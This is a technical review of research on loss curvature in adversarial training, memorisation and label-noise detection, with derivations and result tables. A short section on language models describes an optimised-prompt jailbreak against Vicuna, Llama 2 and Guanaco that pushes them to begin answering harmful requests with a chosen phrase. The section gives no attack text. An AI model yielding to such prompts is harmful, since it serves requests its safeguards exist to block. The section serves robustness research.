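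The other check, which is closer to what H-SAT does in training, compared the upper estimate, with shared gradients, to exact values from power iteration on 1,280 training images for each of three networks. The rank correlations were 0.64 for plain adversarial training, 0.61 for H-SAT and 0.65 for P-SAT. If the two quantities are roughly jointly normal, the estimate puts about 72 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Rank correlation ignores scale, so it can't be used to detect a wrong power of $\alpha$. It is also not evidence that the estimate measures curvature, because the loss or the gradient norm might correlate with the exact norm about as well.

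Sitawarin and colleagues define the score as the spectral norm but estimate only the largest positive eigenvalue. They assume that the weights are near a minimum, where negative eigenvalues are few and small. This assumption is least plausible early in training, when H-SAT relies on the score most. It is also doubtful for the Hessians of single images, in which Yao and colleagues measured substantial negative eigenvalues. Even with these shortcuts, H-SAT takes about 50 percent more computing time than plain adversarial training.

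### Results under AutoAttack

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, which makes it less likely that masked gradients explain the results. For every method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, in percent. Attack budgets are on a 0 to 255 scale for colour images and a 0 to 1 scale for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

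| Dataset, network and budget | Plain adversarial training | H-SAT | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 8 | 80.67 / 45.19 | 81.85 / 44.88 | 83.99 / 44.54 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 8 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 86.84 / 50.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 16 | 63.66 / 23.78 | 64.27 / 23.19 | 66.99 / 22.42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 24 | 41.68 / 15.21 | 49.85 / 13.35 | 52.58 / 12.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20, 8 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 56.64 / 22.25 | 57.90 / 22.93 |
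| CIFAR-100, WideResNet, 8 | 60.77 / 24.54 | 61.33 / 25.43 | 62.95 / 24.56 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34, 16 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 69.10 / 35.45 | 72.20 / 31.25 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-34, 24 | 42.55 / 21.05 | 47.50 / 27.75 | 62.15 / 20.00 |
| MNIST, small network, 0.3 | 98.07 / 85.47 | 99.01 / 80.71 | 99.16 / 92.00 |
| MNIST, small network, 0.45 | 11.22 / 11.22 | 98.35 / 54.10 | 97.87 / 58.50 |

H-SAT raised clean accuracy in nine of the ten settings, and P-SAT raised it in all ten. On robust accuracy, H-SAT did better than plain adversarial training in five settings and worse in the other five, including all four on CIFAR-10. P-SAT did better in six and worse in four.

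The largest gain came on MNIST with a budget of 0.45. Plain adversarial training produced a network that gave the same scores to every image, and no change of optimiser, learning rate or random seed made it train effectively at budgets of 0.35 or more. Both curriculum methods avoided this failure, but so did DAT, which doesn't use the Hessian and reached 65.7 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 54.1 for H-SAT. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, raising the budget gradually also worked for narrow digit networks that otherwise failed to train. Starting with weak attacks clearly helps when training would otherwise collapse, but the benefit doesn't seem to come from using the Hessian norm as the score.

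H-SAT's strongest results are on Imagenette. At a budget of 16, it was 7.45 points more robust than plain adversarial training and 4.2 points more robust than P-SAT. All the Imagenette figures are multiples of 0.05, which suggests a test set of 2,000 images. Sampling error on these differences would then be about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the gains. However, plain adversarial training reached only 49 percent on clean images, while TRADES, a method that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack, reached 78. This baseline may have had trouble training, as on MNIST.

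On the CIFAR datasets, no robust accuracy differs from the baseline by more than three points. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, and small changes in settings can have a larger effect. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 7 points. Sitawarin and colleagues used one weight decay per dataset, which treats the methods equally, but the same value may suit one method better than another. H-SAT and P-SAT also had several possible schedules for $\lambda$, a setting that plain adversarial training doesn't have.

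Sitawarin and colleagues summarise each method by the sum of its clean and robust accuracy, which they present as one simple measure among many, without arguing that it is the best. P-SAT has a higher sum than H-SAT in nine of ten settings, although H-SAT has higher robust accuracy in six. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24, both methods have a higher sum than plain adversarial training even though both are less robust, because they gain 8 to 11 points on clean images. A method with little robustness can also have a high sum. On Imagenette at a budget of 16, TRADES has a sum of 87, compared with 77 for plain adversarial training, although it classifies only 8.9 percent of attacked images correctly.

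Sitawarin and colleagues say they expected P-SAT to do better, and they name two weaknesses of H-SAT. It relies on a series of approximations to make the computation practical, and the confidence term can make the norm as small for confident errors as for easy images. Keeping the norm small early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the network sees only easy examples. In their talk, they said the probability gap is more strongly connected to difficulty.

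The second weakness would remain even if the norm were exact and took no time to compute. H-SAT's ranking could let the attack continue on an image that the network already gets badly wrong but stop it on one near the decision boundary. P-SAT would stop attacking the first image, and it would continue with the second if that image's gap were still within the limit.

### Curvature and the generalisation gap

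Both methods were meant to improve accuracy on new data by leading training to flatter regions of parameter space. To check whether the regions were flatter, Sitawarin and colleagues tracked the top eigenvalue and trace of the parameter Hessian, and the norm of the gradient, on a fixed sample of CIFAR-10 training images attacked with PGD. The curves were erratic until the learning rate fell at epoch 40. From then on, P-SAT produced the flattest network, with the smallest eigenvalue and trace, even though H-SAT is the method that ranks images by curvature. H-SAT had the second smallest values and plain adversarial training the largest.

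For the second step, they measured the generalisation gap over the last 20 epochs at a budget of 8. The gap here is the robust accuracy on training images minus the robust accuracy on test images.

| Method | Gap, with 95 percent interval | Order by top eigenvalue and trace | Order by gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAT | 2.08 ± 0.21 | 2nd | 1st (smallest) |
| P-SAT | 2.33 ± 0.24 | 1st (smallest) | 2nd |
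| Plain adversarial training | 2.42 ± 0.18 | 3rd | 3rd |

The three methods do not rank the same by gap as by spectral norm and trace, although the paper describes the orders as consistent. Plain adversarial training comes last on every measure, but P-SAT had the lowest curvature without having the smallest gap. The order of the gaps does match that of the gradient norm, though with only three methods this could easily be chance.

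All three intervals overlap, but if they are taken at face value, H-SAT's gap is probably smaller than the baseline's, because the difference of 0.34 exceeds its margin of error of about 0.28. The other differences are within the margin of error. However, successive epochs of one training run are not independent, and they don't show how much the gap would change with a new random seed.

The gaps are also very small, whereas the ReLU network that Singla and colleagues trained without early stopping had a gap of 33 points. There was therefore hardly any robust overfitting here for a flatter loss to prevent. The flatter networks also did not resist attacks better. The learning rates show that the curvature plots are for the ResNet-20, and its robust accuracy fell as flatness increased: 45.19 percent for plain adversarial training, 44.88 for H-SAT and 44.54 for P-SAT. These differences are too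 small to show that flatness reduces robust accuracy.

Where H-SAT improves on plain adversarial training, the Hessian ranking may not be the reason. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the average size of the perturbations grew during training under both of their methods. Holding back any part of the batch weakens the attack, and a gradually growing perturbation budget can help by itself. Running H-SAT with random or reversed rankings, on the same schedule for $\lambda$, would separate the effect of the ranking from that of the growing budget, but the published experiments don't include this comparison.

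## Curvature along the path of an attack: low for easy examples and for confident errors

Sitawarin and colleagues used logistic regression to illustrate the weakness they saw in H-SAT, that confident errors can have as small a Hessian norm as easy images. Whether this problem also affects deep networks depends on which Hessian one measures.

### The confidence term

In a two-class problem, let $z$ be the network's raw score for an image whose correct label is positive, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the predicted probability of that label. The loss is then $-\log p$.

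| Probability $p$ | Score $z$ | Loss | Slope of the loss, $1-p$ | Confidence term, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

A successful attack moves an image down the rows of this table. The loss and its slope rise throughout, but the confidence term peaks at the decision boundary and then falls back to its starting value.

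To see how the confidence term enters the Hessian, let $v$ stand for either the image or the weights. Differentiating the loss twice gives

$$\nabla_v^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla_v z\,\nabla_v z^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla_v^2 z.$$

The input Hessian and the parameter Hessian are each a sum of two parts. The confidence part is the confidence term times a matrix built from the score's gradient. The gradient part is the slope of the loss times the curvature of the score. The loss is close to its steepest for a confident error, so the gradient part then gets almost its full weight.

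The gradient part is zero when the score is linear in $v$. In logistic regression, the score is linear in both the image and the weights, so the illustration by Sitawarin and colleagues is exact. In a ReLU network, the score is linear in the image almost everywhere, and in the weights of any one layer, but not in the weights of several layers at once.

The input Hessian of a ReLU network therefore does have this problem. If the norm of the score's gradient is 20 throughout the attack, the spectral norm is 4 at $p = 0.99$, 100 at $p = 0.5$ and 4 again at $p = 0.01$. With a smooth activation function, the score is also curved, and the gradient part of the Hessian can keep the curvature high after the image has crossed the boundary.

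Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, tested how much input curvature matters for explanations of a network's decisions. They computed explanations for 1,000 ImageNet images with and without the Hessian. The two versions were similar when the network was confident but could differ considerably when it was unsure. This fits the formula, which depends on the network's confidence and not on whether its prediction is correct.

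### The last layer

With more than two classes, the last layer has the simplest parameter Hessian. Let $\phi$ be the vector of features that enters this layer, $W$ its weight matrix and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities for $k$ classes. For one example, the Hessian with respect to $W$ is

$$H = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) \otimes \phi\phi^\top,$$

where $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times $\phi\phi^\top$. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. If someone relabels a picture of a cat as a dog, the loss may jump from 0.01 to 10, but the last-layer Hessian stays exactly the same. No statistic of it can distinguish a confident correct answer from an equally confident error with the same features.

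The trace is $\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$. The spectral norm is $\|\phi\|^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and it sends the vector of all ones to zero, so at most $k-1$ of its eigenvalues are positive. Their sum is at most $k-1$ times the largest of them, which gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{k-1} \le \|H\|_2 \le \mathrm{tr}(H).$$

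The trace and the norm are equal when there are two classes, but with ten classes the trace can be nine times the norm, and the two measures can rank images differently. Suppose that $\phi$ has length 1. If the network gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, the trace is 0.9 and the norm is 0.1. If it gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each and the rest 0, both measures are 0.5. The first image therefore has the larger trace, although its norm is only a fifth of the second image's.

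The difference between the trace and the norm matters less when the network is confident. If the classes other than the predicted one have total probability $q$, the norm is at least $q(1-q)\|\phi\|^2$ and the trace is at most $q(2-q)\|\phi\|^2$. For small $q$, the trace is therefore at most about twice the norm, however many classes there are. If the trace falls nearly to zero, the norm does too.

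### Relative sharpness during an attack

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, measured last-layer curvature at each step of an attack. They used relative sharpness, which for one example is

$$\kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

This is very fast to compute. The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and ten classes, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries, but the formula uses only the features, the probabilities and the size of the weights.

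Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a WideResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way. They then attacked the test images with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, the average relative sharpness of all four networks rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in a fairly sharp region, but the attack again ended in a very flat one. They call this flat region of confident errors the uncanny valley.

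The same team extended the work in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025; ICLR 2026). They interpret the peak in sharpness as the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. The formula supports this interpretation, but images cross the boundary at different steps, so the peak of an average curve only roughly marks the crossing.

A high loss alone would not produce the valley. If a network gives the correct class a probability of $10^{-9}$ and splits the rest equally between two wrong classes, the loss is 20.7, but the sum in the formula is still 0.5. The fall towards zero means that PGD usually makes the network nearly certain of one wrong class.

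In practice, clean images and confident errors differ in flatness. Walter and colleagues used a single threshold on relative sharpness to tell clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images, and were right 92 percent of the time on a WideResNet. A threshold could not separate the two groups if they had the same values, as they do in the logistic table. PGD probably pushes the scores further than ordinary training does, which would make the attacked images even flatter than the clean ones. A ranking by last-layer curvature would then put the worst errors among the easiest images. The researchers describe the detection result as preliminary, and an attacker who knew about the threshold could stop the attack earlier.

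### Adversarially trained networks

Walter and colleagues also trained WideResNets adversarially with budgets from 1 to 8, then ran a 20-step attack on them with a budget of 12. When the training budget was 3 or less, sharpness rose and fell much as in ordinary networks, but the turn came later, and it came later still for budgets of 4 and 5. Networks trained with budgets of 6 to 8 stayed in sharp regions to the end of the attack. A stronger 50-step attack with a budget of 24 drove these networks into flat regions too.

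This matters for H-SAT because adversarial training normally uses the same attack budget throughout. The networks trained with a budget of 8 did not reach the valley on average even when attacked with a budget of 12, so most attacked images in such training probably stay near the boundary or on the correct side of it. With two classes, the confidence term and the loss rise together on the correct side, so both rank the images in the same order if the score's gradient is equally large for every image. The reversal would then affect only a minority of images, mainly those the network already gets badly wrong.

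The follow-up study compares curvature in an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one. The average trace was similar, about 0.6 for the ordinary network and 1.0 for the robust one, but the robust network's loss stayed stable over a distance about 20 times as large. Judging by last-layer curvature would therefore have wrongly identified the robust network as easier to attack. Walter and colleagues attribute the main difference between the networks to the robust one's lower confidence.

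### Language models

The evidence for language models is weaker. Walter and colleagues attacked Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, three chat models with about seven billion parameters each. The attack searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with a chosen phrase. They ran 100 iterations on each of 100 requests and averaged relative sharpness over the tokens, the pieces of text that the model predicts one at a time.

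For Vicuna, sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was fainter for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Individual attacks on each model showed a rise and fall, but they reached regions not nearly as flat as those for undefended image classifiers. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flatter regions, since searching over text is harder than making small changes to pixels.

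Another weakness of the comparison with images is that an attack on an image classifier raises the loss on the correct label, while this attack lowers the loss on the attacker's chosen phrase. Low curvature at the end of the attack would mean that the model had become confident in that phrase, so the prompt would look like an easy example on the measured loss. The last-layer formula still applies, but the results don't show curvature falling while the measured loss rises.

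### From flat weights to a stable loss

Low curvature at a clean image may still be informative. Walter and colleagues prove a bound that connects relative sharpness to how much an attack can raise the loss. They prove it by converting a change in the image into an equivalent change in the last layer's weights.

Let the earlier layers change the features by at most $L$ times the change in the image, and let the clean features have length at least $r$. If the attack moves the image a distance of at most $\delta$, the new features equal $\phi + \Delta A\phi$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta \le L\delta/r$. The last layer is linear, so

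$$W(\phi + \Delta A\phi) = (W + \Delta WA)\,\phi.$$

The attacked image therefore has the same loss as the clean image would have with slightly different last-layer weights. A Taylor expansion in those weights gives

$$\text{rise in loss} \le \Delta\,\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W \ell\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2 \kappa + \text{remainder}.$$

The spectral norm would be enough for the quadratic term, but the proof replaces it with the larger trace. Walter and colleagues then assume that the weights are at a minimum, drop the gradient term and bound the remainder. For $k$ classes and $m$ features, with images scaled to length at most 1, they obtain

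$$\text{rise in loss} \le \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,\delta^2 + \frac{k m L^6}{24 r^3}\,\delta^3.$$

The assumption that the loss is at a minimum is a strong one. The gradient for one example is $(p-y)\phi^\top$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It vanishes only if the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which no finite weights achieve, and in that limit $\kappa$ is zero too. High confidence doesn't justify dropping the gradient either. With two classes, a small error probability $q$, and $a = \Delta\|W\|\|\phi\|$, the gradient term is about $1.4\,qa$ and the curvature term about $qa^2$. Both are proportional to $q$, so higher confidence shrinks them by the same factor, and the gradient term is larger when $a$ is below 1.4.

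Even perfect flatness guarantees only a limited distance. With $\kappa = 0$, the cubic term allows the loss to rise by $c$ at

$$\delta = \frac{r}{L^2}\left(\frac{24c}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Doubling $L$ cuts this distance to a quarter, so a flat last layer offers little protection if the earlier layers amplify small changes. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight guarantee. Their explicit formula for the safe distance at other values of $\kappa$ also adds a term that it should subtract, so the bound on the loss is the more reliable result.

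### Rescaling the last layer

Walter and colleagues varied sharpness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant $s$, which changes the curvature but not the predicted labels. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 very small PGD steps, which left its accuracy at 90 percent, and computed the loss along the attack paths for values of $s$ from 0.25 to 50. Larger values gave smaller rises in loss. At $s = 50$, the loss in their example stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply.

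A two-class model with one feature $\phi$ and the score $s\phi$ behaves in the same way. Let the attack move $\phi$ from 1 to $-1$:

| Feature $\phi$ | Loss, $s=1$ | Loss, $s=10$ | Curvature in $\phi$, $s=1$ | Curvature in $\phi$, $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.00005 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 25 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 10.0 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

The decision boundary is at $\phi = 0$ for both values of $s$. Increasing $s$ flattens the loss on both sides of the boundary and makes the ridge between them a hundred times as sharp. An attacker still needs the same change to cause an error, but the loss is a weaker sign that the boundary is near.

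The experiment therefore supports a claim about the loss rather than the label. Walter and colleagues define an adversarial example by how much the loss rises, so rescaling a network can make it more robust by their definition without changing its predictions.

In another test, they attacked the rescaled networks with ordinary PGD and a budget of 8. Accuracy under attack rose from 0 percent at $s = 1$ to 93 percent at $s = 100$, the same as on clean images. This was gradient masking, because adversarial examples made at $s = 1$ still fooled the rescaled networks every time. The researchers say the attacks failed because gradient methods cannot succeed without curvature. This can't be the full explanation, since a linear loss has no curvature and is easy to attack. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient can guide it. More likely, the gradient became so small that the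 computer rounded it to zero.

### Wider stable regions around flat images

The clearest evidence in favour of curvature comes from comparing clean images under one network. For each image, Walter and colleagues counted how many small attack steps it took before the loss rose sharply. Images with lower relative sharpness before the attack tended to need more steps. The relation was strong for the CIFAR-10 networks and weaker for the CIFAR-100 networks. It also held for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which they tested with an attack budget 20 times as large.

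Relative sharpness may predict the width of the stable region mainly because it reflects the network's confidence, which the predicted probabilities already show. In a linear two-class model, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the score's gradient, so a correctly classified image with a high score is far from the boundary and also has a small confidence term.

The relation also doesn't hold for images that have already crossed the boundary. A confident error can lie in a wide, stable region too, where further small perturbations don't change the wrong answer.

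### The curvature between layers

All these measurements use the trace for one layer at a time, while H-SAT ranks images by the spectral norm for all the weights together. Walter and colleagues argue that the last layer determines the rest. Let $H_l$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the values that enter the ReLUs of layer $l$, $W_l$ the layer's weights, and $D_l$ a diagonal matrix that switches off the inactive units. Then

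$$H_{l-1} = W_l^\top D_l H_l D_l W_l.$$

If the Hessian is zero at the output, it is zero at every earlier layer. In a test on 500 images, relative sharpness in all four of the earlier WideResNet layers measured rose and fell as it did in the last layer, but with much higher peaks.

However, the recursion covers only blocks of the parameter Hessian that pair weights within one layer. In blocks that pair weights from different layers, the gradient part does not vanish. Walter and colleagues' proof that the entire Hessian vanishes assumes a local optimum, where the gradient is zero, but at a confident error the gradient is far from zero. *Model Merging* (2026) also leaves out the blocks that pair weights from different layers when it bounds the parameter Hessian of a ReLU network, by setting the second derivative of the network's output with respect to all its parameters to zero.

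The two-weight network $z = w_1 w_2 x$ with $x = 1$ and a positive label shows what can be missing. The calculation is original to this report.

| Weights | $p$ | Loss | Curvature in $w_2$ alone | Trace | Eigenvalues | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.145, 2.145) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| (2.145, 0) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.34, −0.19 | 1.34 |
| (2.145, −2.145) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.08, −0.99 | 1.08 |

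Curvature in the last weight alone falls back to its starting value, as in the measurements on deep networks, but the full spectral norm is 13 times as large for the confident error as for the confident correct answer. Keeping the weights at $(2.145, 2.145)$ and changing $x$ from 1 to $-1$ gives the same norm of 1.08, so the effect does not depend on changing the weights.

The large eigenvalues come from the off-diagonal entry, $p(1-p)w_1w_2 - (1-p)$, which is $-1.04$ for the confident error. The trace misses them because it sums only the diagonal entries. Even the trace over all the layers of a ReLU network would miss the curvature between layers.

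This also happens in larger networks. In a two-class ReLU network made of fully connected layers, let $h$ be the vector that enters the second-to-last layer. If at least one unit in that layer is active, the mixed second derivatives of the score between the last two layers form a block with norm $\|h\|$. As $p$ approaches zero, the confidence part disappears and the slope of the loss approaches 1, so the norm of the full Hessian is at least about $\|h\|$. When the network is confidently right, both parts disappear.

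Sitawarin and colleagues may therefore have been too pessimistic about their score. Their warning holds for the last layer, but the exact Hessian norm over all the weights need not be small for a confident error. In the two-weight example, the curvature along the gradient, which H-SAT tries to estimate, is also 1.08 for the confident error.

Even so, images ranked by the norm would not be in order of difficulty. In the example, the undecided network has a larger norm than the confidently wrong one, and the gap grows with the weights. The norm is 6.3 for the undecided network with weights of 5 and 0, but only 1.0 for the confidently wrong network with weights of 5 and $-5$, although its loss is 25.

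Real networks could behave quite differently. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) splits the parameter Hessian into the same two parts and observes that the gradient part generally doesn't produce large eigenvalues. The gradient part shrinks as a network fits its training data, but a network has not fitted an example that it gets confidently wrong.

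Their experiments show that the gradient part can affect training. Penalizing the size of the gradient improved networks with GELU activations and harmed networks with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. When they gave ReLU an artificial second derivative in the penalty's calculations, accuracy nearly matched GELU's. These tests mainly concern bending within layers, so they don't measure the size of the blocks between layers.

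Other evidence is also mixed. Omae and colleagues cite a finding that the Hessian eigenvalues of intermediate layers strongly resemble those of the whole network, which would support measuring only one layer. But in 2018 Yao and colleagues found substantial negative eigenvalues in the parameter Hessian for a single image. The confidence part has no negative eigenvalues, so these must have come from the gradient part.

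It is uncertain how large the gradient part is compared with the confidence part for ordinary images. If the score's gradient with respect to all the weights had a squared norm of 1,000, a correctly classified image with $p = 0.98$ would have a Hessian norm of about 20 from the confidence part alone. It would still look harder than a confident error with a Hessian norm of 10. If the squared gradient norm were 100, the same image would have a Hessian norm of about 2 and would look easier than the error.

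To settle this question, researchers could measure the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the full parameter Hessian for individual images at every step of a PGD attack. They would also need to record the loss and last-layer norm at each step, and measure the confidence part separately. The test should include ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and checkpoints from early in training, when H-SAT holds back the most images. With 1,000 images, eleven points on each attack path and 20 Lanczos steps per point, each network would need 220,000 Hessian-vector products. That is about as much arithmetic as nine training passes through CIFAR-10, but it would run more slowly because the program has to process each image separately.

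## Ranking training examples: curvature compared with loss-based scores

Even an exact Hessian norm would be a useful difficulty score only if the images it ranks as hard really are hard to learn from. Researchers use "hard" in several senses:

- The network currently has a high loss on the image.
- The image is slow to learn, so the network gets it wrong for much of training.
- The image is easy to attack, because a small change causes an error.
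- The image has the wrong label.
- The network has memorised the image, which means that it predicts the label correctly only if the image was in its training set.

Examples that are slow to learn and examples that are easy to attack often overlap, but not always. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is slow to learn, and a network that eventually fits it has memorised it, by which point the photograph's loss is low. A correctly labelled photograph near the decision boundary may be easy to attack even if the network learned it early.

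Sitawarin and colleagues compared their estimate of the Hessian norm with the exact norm, but that comparison doesn't show that either one measures difficulty in any of these senses. Walter and colleagues compared relative sharpness with ease of attack. Other researchers have compared curvature with memorisation and wrong labels, though mostly using the input Hessian and ordinary training.

### Input curvature and memorisation

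Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, scored training images by the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian, averaged over training. They drew $n = 10$ random vectors $v_i$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and compared gradients a small step apart:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\nabla_x \ell(x + h v_i; \theta_t) - \nabla_x \ell(x; \theta_t)\right\|^2.$$

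Here $\theta_t$ are the weights at epoch $t$. Each difference is roughly $hHv_i$, so this is the usual random-probe estimate multiplied by $h^2$. The step $h$ is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The images with the highest scores included fours that look like nines, unusual handbags and labelling errors. For a numerical test, the researchers used memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang published in 2020 after training thousands of networks on different parts of the data. If networks classify an image correctly 95 percent of the time when they have trained on it and 15 percent of the time when they haven't, its memorisation score is 0.8.

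For networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Without weight decay, the similarity was 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and 0.66 on ImageNet. For the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores, it reached 0.90 with weight decay.

These figures are cosine similarities. Unlike a correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages, so two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high value. It is about 0.75 for independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.5 for independent numbers with an exponential distribution. The curvature scores are strongly skewed, so 0.82 probably reflects a real relation, but a rank correlation would better show how well curvature orders the images. The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because all the images in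 that group have high memorisation scores, and a list of similar numbers has a high cosine similarity with any positive list that doesn't vary much. The researchers also chose $h$ by maximising the similarity to the same memorisation scores, though tuning one setting on 50,000 images probably inflated the result only slightly.

Without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, which the published memorisation scores had not revealed. Garg and colleagues say that the network memorised these images, but it can't have done so if the copies are identical, because it must give both the same answer. At best, it can give each label a probability of one half. The confidence term then stays near its maximum for the pair while it shrinks for other images, which would put the pair at the top of the ranking. High curvature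 here indicates conflicting labels rather than memorisation, which still makes it useful for finding errors in a dataset.

The researchers also randomly changed the labels of 1 to 10 percent of the images and trained networks on the resulting datasets. The table gives the chance, in percent, that an image with a changed label scores higher than one with an unchanged label. Random guessing would give 50. Confident Learning uses cross-validation to look for label errors.

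| Dataset and share corrupted | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, 10% | 96.1 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 84.2 | 92.4 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 81.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 85.0 | 83.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 83.4 | 84.6 | 84.3 |

Curvature did best when few labels were wrong, but even then someone cleaning a dataset would have to check many correctly labeled images. With 500 corrupted labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a score of 97.4 means about 1,300 correctly labeled images rank above the average mislabeled one. The comparison leaves out average loss over the same epochs, so some of curvature's advantage over confidence may come from averaging. Garg and colleagues don't claim that curvature is the best way to find wrong labels.

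### Why averaging over epochs helps

On CIFAR-100, the average curvature around training images rose until about epoch 20, when the network began to overfit, and then fell. Garg and colleagues explain the fall with a two-dimensional example. Once the network had classified every training point correctly, the decision boundary hardly moved, but training kept pushing the class scores apart, which shrank the confidence term.

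A simplified two-class calculation shows how this can make a single measurement misleading. Suppose the gradient of the raw score has length 1 for both images below. The curvature of a ReLU network is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the dataset's label.

| Stage of training | Typical image, $p$ | Curvature | Mislabelled image, $p$ | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
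| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Early | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Middle | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| End | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Average | | 0.065 | | 0.13 |

Of the four measurements, only the average curvature distinguishes the images. It does so because the mislabelled image passes the decision boundary late, and so has high curvature after the typical image's has fallen. Squaring the curvature, as Garg and colleagues do, also makes the mislabelled image's average about twice as large. The average loss separates the images more clearly, at 0.18 for the typical image and 1.50 for the mislabelled one, because the loss stays high while the network is confidently wrong.

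In the real networks, measuring curvature at a single epoch was more reliable than this. The 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images had a higher average curvature than the rest of the training set at every epoch. Curvature measured at a single epoch just before overfitting began matched the memorisation scores as well as the running average did. The match got worse at later epochs, especially without weight decay. Averaging is therefore useful mainly because it removes the need to know when to measure.

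### Copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, sometimes reproduce their training images. Training minimises the squared error between an original image and the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy version. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curvature of this loss kept rising late in training. This may be because the loss has no confidence term.

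They trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 images from each model. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Their main measure was the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian, but some ImageNet experiments used the trace.

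Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began to rise before copying started. The gap between training and held-out curvature was more informative. For the face models, the two curvatures diverged at about the time copying accelerated. On ImageNet, held-out curvature fell to a minimum and then rose as copying became heavy, while held-out loss kept falling and did not indicate the problem.

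Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative gap passes a threshold, which requires no generated images. They acknowledge that the gap peaked on ImageNet only after copying was already widespread, so its peak comes too late to serve as the signal. The amount of copying also depended heavily on the number of training pictures. With 128, it reached 99.8 percent of generated images after 150,000 steps. With 1,024, it reached only 19.9 percent after two million steps, and with 2,048 it never exceeded 0.57 percent. (The paper's main text says that every model except the one with 4,096 pictures reached 100 percent, which contradicts these detailed figures.)

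Curvature was much less useful for single images. When the model trained on 128 faces was copying heavily, it reproduced every training image, some far more often than others. An image's curvature didn't predict how often it was copied. On ImageNet, the images copied at a given checkpoint generally had higher average curvature than the rest, but curvature could still be a poor predictor for individual images.

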